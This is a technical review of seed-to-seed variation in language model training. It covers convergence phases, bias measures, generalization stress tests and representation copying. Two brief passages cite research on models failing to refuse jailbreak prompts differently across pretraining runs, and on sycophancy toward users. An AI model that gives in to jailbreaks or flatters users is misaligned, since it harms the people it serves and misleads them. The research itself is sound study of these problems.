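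$$\mathrm{conv}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are two runs of the recipe. The minus sign makes higher values mean greater similarity, with zero as the maximum. The researchers average this over many contexts to get the expected convergence. They estimated it from five runs at each of the five PolyPythias sizes, using 4,662 tokens of text held back from training.

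### Four phases of training

Fehlauer and colleagues found that the similarity between runs changes in four phases rather than increasing steadily. The first three phases are over by step 2,000, after about 1.4% of training.

The similarity between runs hardly changes until about step 16, a period the researchers call the uniform phase. The random initial weights make every model give nearly equal probability to every token, with small variations that differ from run to run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, starts very low, so the first few steps have little effect.

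From step 16 to about step 256, the runs' predictions become much more alike. During this sharp-convergence phase, the models learn how common each token is and base their predictions mostly on that rather than on context. Every run trains on text with the same overall token frequencies, so the runs move toward the same predictions.

The runs then become less alike until about step 2,000. In this sharp-divergence phase, the models begin to use context, and apparently each run does so differently at first. Their average loss keeps falling, so their predictions get closer to the true distribution of text even as they diverge from one another.

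An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose two contexts are equally common and only "tea" or "coffee" can follow them. "Tea" follows the first context 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Two runs that have learned only the overall word frequencies give each word a probability of 0.5 in both contexts, so each run has a loss of 0.69 and the divergence between them is zero. If one run then learns the right probabilities for only the first context and the other for only the second, each run's loss falls to 0.51, but the average divergence between them rises to 0.44. Once both runs have learned both contexts, their loss falls to 0.33 and the divergence returns to zero.

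After step 2,000, the PolyPythias runs slowly become more alike again, though never identical. Larger models converge faster during this phase, while the smallest hardly converge and finish about as different from one another as they were at the start.

The last phase starts when induction heads appear. These are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues inferred this timing from how much better the models predict a sentence's 500th token when given 400 preceding tokens instead of 50. They suggest that induction heads may make training more stable as well as helping models use context.

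The timing alone cannot establish that induction heads cause the convergence, because the learning rate also peaks around step 2,000 and then declines. Smaller updates could let runs settle into similar predictions with or without induction heads. But the learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the three smallest models share the same learning rates but differ in how far they converge. An experiment that blocked induction heads from forming, or moved the learning-rate peak, could separate the two explanations.

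The researchers found broadly the same phases on the BLiMP grammar test, where they compared how each run divides its probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentence of each pair. They also saw divergence followed by slow reconvergence in the MultiBERTs, which predict hidden words instead of the next one. The MultiBERTs have no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so the researchers could not tell whether the first two phases occur there.

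### Which words do runs agree on?

In the first two phases, the divergence is similar in almost every context because the models are not yet using context. After that, it varies widely between words, which the average does not show. In a ranking of individual tokens, those in the middle, such as "founded" and "whether", had a divergence of about 0.41. That is slightly more than the divergence of 0.37 between a run that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.5.

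The runs diverge sharply where the next token is rare, and finish less alike than they were before training. They mostly avoid this divergence where the next token is frequent, and continue to give similar predictions. Runs also agree more where the next word is a function word, such as "the", "she", "of" or "could", than where it is a noun, verb or adjective. At 410 million parameters, the runs finish no more alike on nouns than they began, and they agree about as little on proper names as on ordinary nouns. They agree more on verbs, especially base forms and simple past and present forms, and less on participles such as "walking".

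Pieces of words appear at both ends of the ranking. The divergence was only 0.01 for "ptions" and 0.05 for "oration", probably because the preceding letters leave few plausible continuations. It was 2.3 for "äll" and 2.9 for "LEY".

Runs may agree on function words because those words are among the most frequent. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) provide evidence for this in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained five 124M-parameter GPT-2 models with different seeds and recorded the surprisal of a million held-out tokens at 222 checkpoints. Surprisal is the loss at a single token, measured in bits, so a token that the model gives a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of two bits.

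The researchers measured how much each token's surprisal curve differed between runs, then tried to predict that difference from features of the text. Token frequency alone explained 19.5% of the variation. Part of speech explained only another 2.6 percentage points beyond frequency and several features of the context. With those factors accounted for, function words no longer varied consistently less between runs than other words, and overall they varied more than average. Nouns still varied more than verbs or adjectives.

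This suggests that frequency is the main reason runs agree on function words, while nouns are difficult for some further reason. The comparison is imperfect because Chang and colleagues measured differences over all of training, while Fehlauer and colleagues measured them at each checkpoint. All the features together explained only 28% of the variation between runs, so most of a token's sensitivity to the seed remains unexplained.

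Agreement also depends on how predictable a token is. Fehlauer and colleagues found that, by the end of training, runs agreed strongly on tokens that the finished model predicts with near certainty. Divergence was similar across tokens with surprisals from about one bit to more than eight. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead grouped tokens by how uncertain a reference model's prediction was, regardless of which token actually came next. In Pythia models, disagreement shrank more slowly with model size on the most uncertain tokens than on others, so these tokens made up a growing share of the remaining disagreement. They also found that disagreement drops considerably over roughly the first 16 tokens of context, but that longer contexts reduce it only slightly further.

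Fehlauer and colleagues used only 4,662 tokens, all from English-language data. Dividing them by part of speech leaves much smaller groups, so fine distinctions, such as those between verb forms, are less certain than the gap between frequent and rare tokens. The five runs used at 410M also include seed 3, one of the two that failed. Seed 3 is in four of the ten possible pairs, so the 410M results probably understate how similar healthy runs are.

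### High correlations between runs

Runs look much more alike when they are compared by correlation. In the five GPT-2 models, the correlation between two runs' surprisals stayed above 0.95 from step 1,000 to the end of training at step one million. Chang and colleagues also found that individual tokens often became suddenly harder or easier to predict partway through training, and that the same jumps appeared in separate runs. For a typical token, the surprisal curve from one run was closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Each run saw the data in a different order, so the jumps must reflect a stage of learning that every run reaches rather than the particular texts in a batch.

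Michaelov and colleagues found similar agreement between different network designs when they tested the Parc models on words in ordinary sentences. From step 80 on, the log-probabilities that any two of the 18 models gave to the correct words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when one model was a transformer and the other was not. This figure covers only small models early in training.

Michaelov and colleagues also tried to predict the models' log-probabilities from three simple quantities:

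- how common the word is in a large text collection;
- how often it follows the four words before it in that collection (its 5-gram probability);
- how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words, judged by a separate set of word vectors.

They applied this analysis to the Parc models, to the GPT-2 models of the Mistral project, and to Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. All went through the same three behavioral phases. First, the influence of word frequency on the predictions rose to a peak. It then fell while the influence of 5-gram probability grew. Finally, both leveled off.

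At the peak of the first phase, when the models predict mainly by frequency, the three quantities together explain 86% to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. This share then drops, furthest in the largest models, but never falls below half after the earliest steps. It measures how closely one model follows simple statistics of the text, not how closely separate runs agree. Separate runs agree at the peak of the first phase because those statistics are the same for all of them, which is also why Fehlauer and colleagues find sharp convergence there.

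The correlations and the KL divergence follow a similar course. In the GPT-2 models, the correlation between runs is highest when the runs predict by frequency, dips as their predictions come to resemble those of a 5-gram model, and then rises steadily. But the correlation hardly changes during the dip, while the KL divergence in the smallest PolyPythias models returns to roughly its starting level and stays there.

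### How a high correlation and a large divergence can both hold

One reason is that words differ enormously in how predictable they are. Some have a surprisal close to zero and others ten bits or more, and any competent model will find roughly the same words easy and the same words hard. This shared pattern dominates the correlation. If two runs' surprisals have the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation $r$, then the differences between them have a standard deviation of

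$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

Suppose that $s$ is 4 bits. With a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of the differences is about 1.3 bits. When two runs differ by that much on a word, one gives it 2.4 times the probability that the other does. With a correlation of 0.93, the ratio is 2.8. Largely the same words would be hard to predict in both runs, but the probabilities would still differ by a factor of two or more for many of them.

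Some differences also have no effect on correlation. Fehlauer and colleagues give the example of two models that predict only by word frequency and differ in temperature, a setting that makes all predictions more or less confident. Suppose there are three words, and one model always gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Cubing these numbers and rescaling them to add up to one gives a more confident model with probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The log-probabilities of the two models lie on a straight line, so their correlation is exactly 1, but the KL divergence of the second model from the first is 0.23. Correlation can also be low when the probabilities are similar. Two untrained models both give nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, but their small random variations are unrelated, so their correlation is close to zero.

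The correlations in these studies also use less information than the KL divergence. They use only the probability of the word that actually came next, while the KL divergence covers every token in the vocabulary. If two runs both give the right word a probability of 0.4, but one gives most of the remaining 0.6 to a single wrong word and the other spreads it over hundreds, only the KL divergence would reflect the difference.

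The choice of test words also widens the gap. Michaelov and colleagues used only words that form a single token in every model they tested, in sentences with no capital letters after the first word. This excludes most names and all words that a tokenizer splits into pieces. Fehlauer and colleagues used ordinary text from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. Their sample included proper nouns, on which even the 410M runs failed to converge, and word pieces such as "LEY", on which the runs differed most.

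## Do separate runs acquire the same social biases and refusal behavior?

Runs of the same recipe can differ widely in how strongly they associate occupations with men or women, even when they are about equally accurate. Most research on models' opinions and errors of judgment compares different recipes rather than different seeds, so it is less clear whether runs also differ in these.

### The Winogender test

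Much of the evidence on gender bias comes from Winogender, a test of how a program interprets pronouns. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test, which has 720 sentences covering 60 occupations. Each sentence contains a person with an occupation, a second person and a pronoun. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though "she" knew it was too late, so "she" must be the paramedic. In the matching sentence, "she" was already dead, so "she" must be the passenger. Changing "she" to "he" or "they" does not change the right answer. Ten people judged each sentence, and the majority chose the intended answer for 718 of them.

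A program that relies on stereotypes will treat "she" and "he" differently. For each occupation, the bias score is the percentage of "she" sentences in which the program links the pronoun to the occupation, minus the same percentage for "he" sentences. If a program picks the nurse in three of the four "she" sentences and two of the four "he" sentences, the score for nurses is 75 − 50 = 25. A negative score means the program links the occupation to "he" more often.

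Sellam and colleagues reduced these scores to one number per model, the correlation between an occupation's bias score and the share of women in that occupation in US labor statistics. A correlation near 1 means the model's pronoun choices closely follow the real gender balance of occupations, and zero means there is no such pattern. Halving every bias score would leave the correlation unchanged, so it doesn't measure how large the bias is.

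Rudinger and colleagues caution that the test can reveal gender bias in a system but cannot prove its absence. *WinoPron* (2024) criticizes the original analysis for treating grammatical forms of a pronoun, such as "he" and "him", as equivalent and for considering only masculine and feminine pronouns.

### How much the pretraining seed matters

BERT needs further training before it can match pronouns to people, so Sellam and colleagues trained a small network on top of each of the 25 MultiBERTs models, leaving BERT's weights fixed. They trained this network five times per model with different seeds, to separate the effect of the pretraining seed from random variation in training the small network.

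Accuracy on Winogender was similar across the pretraining runs, at 62.6% ± 1.2%, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Averaging the five correlations for each pretraining run gave 0.45 ± 0.11. Averages of five correlations drawn at random from the whole collection, regardless of pretraining seed, varied by only ± 0.05, which is the spread to expect if the pretraining seed did not matter.

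These figures also show roughly how much each source of randomness contributes. Averaging five unrelated scores divides their standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2, so the individual scores must have had a standard deviation of about 0.11. The averages for each pretraining run vary as much as the individual scores, so retraining the small network must have changed the bias score much less than changing the pretraining seed did. Even allowing for rounding in the published figures, the pretraining seed accounts for at least about two-thirds of the variance.

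The researchers checked this by training 25 small networks for each of five pretraining runs. Most of the five looked more alike than before, but seed 1 still stood out. Its average bias correlation was 0.571, compared with 0.368 for seed 0. The difference of 0.203 had a p-value of 0.009 under the Multi-Bootstrap, their method for handling noise from both runs and test items. That p-value makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers tested one of ten possible pairs and chose one that included the obvious outlier. The comparison across all 25 runs does not have this problem.

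### Earlier results with BERT-Large

The 2020 study that described underspecification had already found such differences in a larger BERT. It pretrained five 340-million-parameter models with different seeds and fine-tuned each 20 times per task. Accuracy on ordinary pronoun questions stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between the models' gender bias on the Winogender sentences and labor statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

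The second task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The bias test was whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The correlation between these ratings and labor statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On both tasks, a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its bias, so the most accurate run would not reliably be the least biased.

Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar biases, especially on the pronoun task. The published statistics imply that the pretraining seed accounted for between a quarter and a third of the variance in the correlations, a smaller share than in the MultiBERTs experiment. This is probably because the 2020 study fine-tuned BERT itself, which gives the fine-tuning seed more influence than training a small network on top of fixed weights. The estimate of the share is rough because there were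 only five pretraining runs.

The same five models were also tested on StereoSet, which measures stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion and needs no fine-tuning. Its overall score combines a model's preference for stereotypical sentences with its ability to reject nonsensical ones. The five models' scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data.

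### Testing a way to reduce bias

Such large differences between runs make it hard to judge a method for reducing bias by testing it on one model. Sellam and colleagues tested counterfactual data augmentation, which adds sentences with randomly swapped gendered pronouns to the training text to weaken associations such as the one between "nurse" and "she". They trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on the altered text. The average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001), and accuracy hardly changed. Bias fell in most runs, but not all.

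The researchers also trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text. These models averaged 0.19, but the further drop from 0.26 could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The new models also had to predict fewer hidden words in each passage, 20 instead of 80, so the altered text was not the only change.

The paper gives an invented example of how a single model could mislead. A researcher measures a bias of 0.35 in one BERT model, 0.25 after extra training to reduce bias, and 0.30 in a new model trained with the same method from the start. The extra training seems to work better than starting again, but the 0.05 gap could be due to the new model's different pretraining run, since it is less than half the standard deviation between runs.

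In the experiment, the models trained from scratch had the lower average bias. If bias varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 under both methods, comparing one model of each kind, from unrelated runs, would give the opposite order about one time in three. Such a comparison could make the method look harmful, because the least biased ordinary runs scored about 0.1, below the treated models' average of 0.26.

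### Gender measures in PolyPythias

Van der Wal and colleagues followed three gender measures through the training of the PolyPythias models:

- Gender agreement, from the BLiMP grammar test, measures how often a model prefers a sentence such as "Mary hurt herself" to "Mary hurt himself".
- CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two nearly identical sentences.
- Simple Co-occurrence Bias measures how often a model prefers a male word, such as "man", to a female one in a short template sentence.

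The models began to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, and at about the same time they shifted abruptly toward male words. Their preference for stereotypical sentences also grew around then, but less sharply. The shift toward male words began while the models still predicted mainly by word frequency. If male words are more common in the training text, this could explain both the shift and its similar timing across runs.

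The two bias measures varied widely across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the variation comes from unreliable benchmarks, with too few or poorly written test items, rather than from real differences in bias. Small tests can produce such a spread by chance. On a hypothetical test of 300 sentence pairs, if each run were equally likely to prefer either sentence, scores would have a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points.

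This explanation cannot cover every case, because in MultiBERTs large differences between pretraining runs remained after repeated measurement reduced the noise. But MultiBERTs used a different kind of model and a different test, so it cannot show that the PolyPythias differences are real. Scoring a PolyPythias model again on the same sentences would not help, because its probabilities would be the same. Splitting each benchmark in half, as Jordan did with images, would be more informative, because real differences should show up in both halves.

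*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such tests. It compared branches of one pretraining run that differ only in the data they received at the end. The branches' ranking on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, changed with the method of scoring the answers. Tests of personality and values showed no consistent differences among the branches.

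### Cognitive biases

Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgment that psychologists first described in people. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number influences an estimate. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested language models for 32 such biases by comparing their answers to a neutral question and a biased version of it. In one anchoring test, the neutral question is what level of resources to allocate to a purpose. The biased version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%.

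To test whether these biases come from pretraining or from later training on instructions, the researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on OLMo's instruction data and on T5's. They used three fine-tuning seeds for each combination and compared the models' scores across all the biases.

Models with the same base model were more alike than models with the same instruction data, but neither effect was large. The average distance between two models' sets of scores was 11% smaller when they shared a base model and 4% smaller when they shared instruction data. The same pattern appeared in Llama-2 and Mistral models that people outside the study had fine-tuned.

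The fine-tuning seed also affected the biases. Some were nearly absent with one seed and much stronger with another, and on average bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on exam questions did. Averaging over the three seeds gave more stable results, which broadly matched those of the original fine-tuned model for more than two-thirds of the biases.

This is evidence that pretraining affects a model's biases, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining seed. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and training data, any of which could explain their different biases. Two OLMo models pretrained from different seeds might have nearly the same biases. Because of the cost, the researchers did not pretrain any models themselves.

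### Opinions and stated values

Later training strongly influences the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of four base models on two sets of instructions, then tested them on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, instead raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Preference training, a later stage that teaches a model to favor some answers over others, usually changed these opinions little, because the favored and rejected answers expressed similar values.

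When the training data contains explicit opinions, it can almost completely determine a model's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. Depending on the mix of answers in the data, the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the Democratic answer on anywhere from 0% to 99% of the questions where it matched one of the two groups. Its training had included reworded versions of these questions. On questions not covered in training, models' answers shifted in the same direction, but less. The models generally exaggerated the imbalance in the data, and the choice and order of training methods affected this more than the choice of base model did.

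Pretraining still affects values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. Those built on Llama and those built on Gemma consistently differed in the weight they gave to agency (roughly, ambition and independence) and communion (warmth and cooperation). Enough data on human preferences narrowed the difference. As with the cognitive biases, the study compared model families rather than seeds.

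Two runs of the same recipe share their training data, so their opinions should be similar on average. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in models' training data and those the models expressed on eight policy issues. The correlation is imprecise because it covers so few issues, and it does not show how much opinions vary between runs trained on the same data.

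Post-training can also change gender associations. Gadhia and Hoyle (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked OLMo 3 models to write stories about people with a given occupation and education. When the prompt did not state a gender, each stage of post-training raised the odds that the model would make the person female. But a shift in the average does not show whether post-training makes separate runs more alike, because moving every run by the same amount would leave the differences between them unchanged.

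Post-training may largely determine the behaviors it directly targets and leave others to the base model, which would reconcile these findings. The opinion data taught models which answers to give, while the instruction data in the study of cognitive biases was not meant to do this. Two runs with the same post-training might then express similar opinions but differ in their less obvious biases. None of these studies repeated pretraining with a new seed, so they cannot test this explanation. Refusal is also a direct target of post-training, yet *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that among 1B models given the same safety training, the pretraining run affected which harmful prompts a model failed to refuse more than the data recipe did.

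## Do separate runs generalize the same way beyond their training data?

Separate runs often generalize differently beyond their training data. Runs that do equally well on familiar data can follow different rules on new kinds of input, and neither the training loss nor an ordinary test shows which rule a run has learned. Most of the evidence comes from small models, usually after fine-tuning, and few studies have directly tested models with more than 1 billion parameters.

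### Why training leaves some behavior open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define underspecification in terms of a model's risk, which is its expected loss on new data of the same kind as the training data:

$$\mathcal{R}_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, $P$ is the distribution the training data comes from, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. A recipe is underspecified if it could produce many different models with about the same low risk.

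The risk is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in $P$. An input that never occurs in $P$ doesn't affect the risk, so two models can treat it in opposite ways and still have the same risk. Similarly, many pairs of numbers solve $x + y = 10$, and something other than the equation has to determine which pair we get. In training, the random seed can determine which of the models with the same risk we get.

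Models can also fail on new data because separate runs learn the same misleading cue. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with surgical ink, so a program trained on their photographs can predict cancer partly from the ink. Using the ink reduces its error on those photographs, so we would expect every run to learn to use it and to fail on photographs without ink. When training is underspecified, several rules fit the training data equally well, so separate runs fail in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues therefore look for differences between seeds as well as a general drop in accuracy.

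In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using data they constructed to fit two rules equally well. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and both are the same "does". For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the main-clause rule gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

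All the questions in the training data were ambiguous. The models from all 50 seeds scored 100% on new ambiguous sentences. On unambiguous sentences, a model scores 100% if it follows the main-clause rule and 0% if it follows the first-verb rule.

Which rule the models learned also depended on the rest of the training data, which included statements they only had to copy. No seed learned the main-clause rule when none of these statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, but most seeds learned it when all of them did. With a mixture, runs whose behavior settled ended up using the main-clause rule either 0% or 100% of the time, while others kept switching between rules even though their accuracy on ambiguous sentences stayed perfect. Many runs never settled when the copied statements had 5 to 20 distinct grammatical structures, but with 50 or more they reliably learned the correct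 rule. The right data can therefore make the seed almost irrelevant. However, these models had a vocabulary of only 72 words, and it is hard to know which of the many rules in ordinary web text are determined as well by the data.

Separate runs can also generalize differently in arithmetic. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) tested models on sums with longer numbers than those in their training data. Some runs added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but accuracy varied greatly with the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that such runs fall into two clusters, with good or poor performance on longer numbers.

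### One BERT, fine-tuned 100 times

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, the best-known demonstration with ordinary language, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On new MNLI items, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average.

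They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works on MNLI, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Random guessing would give 50%, so most of the models were following the shortcut, some of them on every pair.

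Although the 100 runs differed on some kinds of sentences, they all generalized in the same wrong way on passives. These tested whether a model could recognize that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", and no run scored above 4%.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the same models lie in separate basins (regions of low loss with higher loss between them) depending on whether they handle word order well or rely on the shortcut. This fits McCoy and colleagues' explanation that training has many equally good solutions and chance determines which one a run reaches.

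All 100 models in the experiment started from the same pretrained BERT weights. They differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the fine-tuning examples. The results therefore show that randomness in fine-tuning alone can change important rules that a model learns. They do not show how much separate pretraining runs would differ, or whether fine-tuning another pretrained BERT would give equally varied results. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining might add more variation.

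### Stress tests on five pretraining runs

D'Amour and colleagues tested that conjecture with the same five BERT-Large models whose gender associations they measured. They fine-tuned each model 20 times on MNLI, and all 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on ordinary MNLI items. They then evaluated the models on HANS and on other stress tests, which alter the sentences, for example by adding spelling mistakes or empty phrases such as "and true is true".

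| Test | Pretraining share of variance | Rank correlation with ordinary MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same genres as training | 3% | – |
| MNLI, other genres | 49% | 0.11 |
| HANS | 16% | 0.07 |
| Length mismatch | 16% | 0.33 |
| Word overlap | 31% | 0.08 |
| Numerical reasoning | 36% | 0.18 |
| Antonyms | 42% | 0.05 |
| Negation | 48% | 0.17 |
| Spelling errors | 55% | 0.40 |

Like those for the gender tests, these shares are rough estimates calculated from the published $F$ statistics, which compare the variation between pretraining runs with the variation within them. If the pretraining seed had no effect, $F$ would be about 1. With 20 fine-tuning runs per model, the estimated share is $(F-1)/(F+19)$. For the five stress tests that come in two versions, the table uses the one with the same genres as the training data.

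As McCoy and colleagues had conjectured, the pretraining seed affected HANS accuracy. But it accounted for only about a sixth of the variance, and most of the instability on HANS came from fine-tuning. On spelling errors and negation, the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds mattered about equally.

On MNLI items from other genres, pretraining accounts for half of the variance in scores, but that variance is small, with all the models scoring between 83.8% and 84.7%. Scores varied much more on most of the stress tests.

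Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a run because, as the last column shows, it barely predicts how a model will rank on the stress tests, except those for spelling errors and length mismatch. Scores on the stress tests also correlate weakly with one another, with correlations between HANS and the others ranging from −0.1 to 0.2. A run that avoids one shortcut may still rely on another, so no run is the best at generalizing in every respect.

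Jordan's image classifiers likewise differed by more than luck when the test data was of a different kind from the training data.

### 278 runs in an artificial world

The BERT experiments do not show what makes a pretraining run generalize well. Yang and Park (2026) investigated this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using an artificial world simple enough that they could pretrain a model hundreds of times.

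The world contains 5,175 cities on a flat map, each with a code such as p_6400. The training text consists of seven kinds of geometric statement about how the cities are related, such as the distance between two of them. The text never gives the cities' coordinates, so a model has to infer their layout from these relations. Half of the examples do include coordinates, but only for temporary, invented places. The models are six-layer transformers with about 1.6 million weights. Yang and Park trained 278 of them for 656,000 steps each, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data.

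They then fine-tuned every model on a task absent from pretraining. Given four cities, the model had to state the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. During fine-tuning, the four cities in a question were either all in the Americas or all outside them. They tested generalization on questions that mixed the two groups. An answer counted as right if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle, and each run's score was the highest accuracy it reached during fine-tuning.

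Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.06, and always giving the most common angle gives 0.10. Models whose pretraining text never related the two groups to each other reached at most 0.20. Yang and Park therefore counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization.

The final pretraining losses of the 278 runs all lay within a 5% band, but their scores on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 runs scored above 0.205. Of these, 12 scored between 0.30 and 0.40 and three scored 0.40 or more, so the wide range depends on a few exceptional runs. If a score above 0.205 counts as generalizing, two runs picked at random would both fail about 60% of the time, differ about 35% of the time, and both succeed only 5% of the time.

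The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the pretraining seed. Across 43 randomly chosen models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, the pretraining run accounted for 74% of the variance in scores. The result on HANS was the reverse, so the relative effect of the two seeds depends on the task and the models.

Yang and Park also tested whether some initial weights or data orders do well regardless of what they are paired with. They took ten runs and trained 90 new models, each combining the initial weights of one run with the data order of another. A run's original score barely correlated with how well its initial weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). A good result seems to depend on the particular combination. They trained each combination only once, so the experiment could not measure any randomness that the seeds don't control.

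### Why ordinary measures miss the good runs

Keeping the run with the lowest pretraining loss, the natural choice for a developer with many runs, would have helped generalization very little in this experiment. Lower loss went with better generalization, but the correlation was only −0.41, so loss accounted for 17% of the variance. The 27 runs with the lowest loss included two of the 15 best generalizers, and a random choice of 27 would include one or two.

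Most of the variation remained even when runs were compared at the same loss. For 266 runs, Yang and Park fine-tuned from the checkpoint where the loss on held-out text first reached 0.960. The scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. They correlated at 0.84 with the scores of the same runs after full pretraining, so the differences between runs had largely emerged by the time they reached that loss.

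In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) similarly found that models trained on simplified datasets differed in how well they did on later tasks, even when they all reached the lowest possible pretraining loss. But these models differed in size, length of training or training algorithm, not just in seed.

Accuracy on the fine-tuning task itself was not much more useful. On new questions within one group of cities, the median run scored 0.89, and runs that never generalized scored as well as runs that did. This could happen if, for example, a model had an accurate map of the Americas and an accurate map of the rest of the world, but one map was rotated by 30 degrees relative to the other. The model could answer every question within a group, because rotating two lines together does not change the angle between them. If the lines were in different groups,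 its answer would be off by 30 degrees.

A model can also fit the fine-tuning questions by changing its internal map. Yang and Park recorded each model's representation of a city, meaning the internal signals after the fifth of the six layers. During ordinary fine-tuning, the weights changed most in the runs that generalized worst. Yang and Park then added a penalty for changing the representation, so models with an unsuitable map could no longer compensate by changing it. With the penalty, accuracy within a group fell from near the maximum to between 0.10 and 0.86, and its correlation with generalization rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

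A test before fine-tuning also helped somewhat to predict which runs would generalize best. It measured how accurately a linear function could recover the correct angle from the pretrained model's internal activations. The 27 runs that scored highest included seven of the 15 best generalizers.

### Copying a representation from one run to another

These correlations suggest that the representation matters, but they do not establish that it causes good generalization. Yang and Park first tested this by supplying the true map. They added a signal computed from each city's real coordinates to the model's internal signals throughout training. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. (This experiment used a slightly different training setup, so its scores are not comparable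 with those of the 278 runs.)

Next they copied a representation that a run had learned by itself. They chose one of the three best runs as the teacher and a run that had failed to generalize as the recipient. The copying had two stages. In the first, they continued the recipient's pretraining on ordinary text, but added a term to the loss that pulled its representation toward the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}=\big\|h_5(x;\theta)-h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\big\|^2$$

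Here $h_5(x;\theta)$ is the list of signals after the fifth layer when a model with weights $\theta$ is run on the text $x$. In the second stage, they fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task and kept the extra term. The teacher was the pretrained model, which had never been fine-tuned on angles.

For comparison, they trained the recipient to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the pretraining text. They applied both methods to two poor runs from the main experiment and to a model whose pretraining text never related the Americas to the rest of the world.

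| | First poor run | Second poor run | Model with unrelated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the teacher, before and after copying outputs | 0.060 → 0.026 | 0.095 → 0.021 | 0.275 → 0.020 |
| Same most likely token as the teacher, before and after copying outputs | 81% → 83% | 81% → 84% | 76% → 81% |
| Generalization, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Generalization after copying outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
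| Generalization after copying the representation | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

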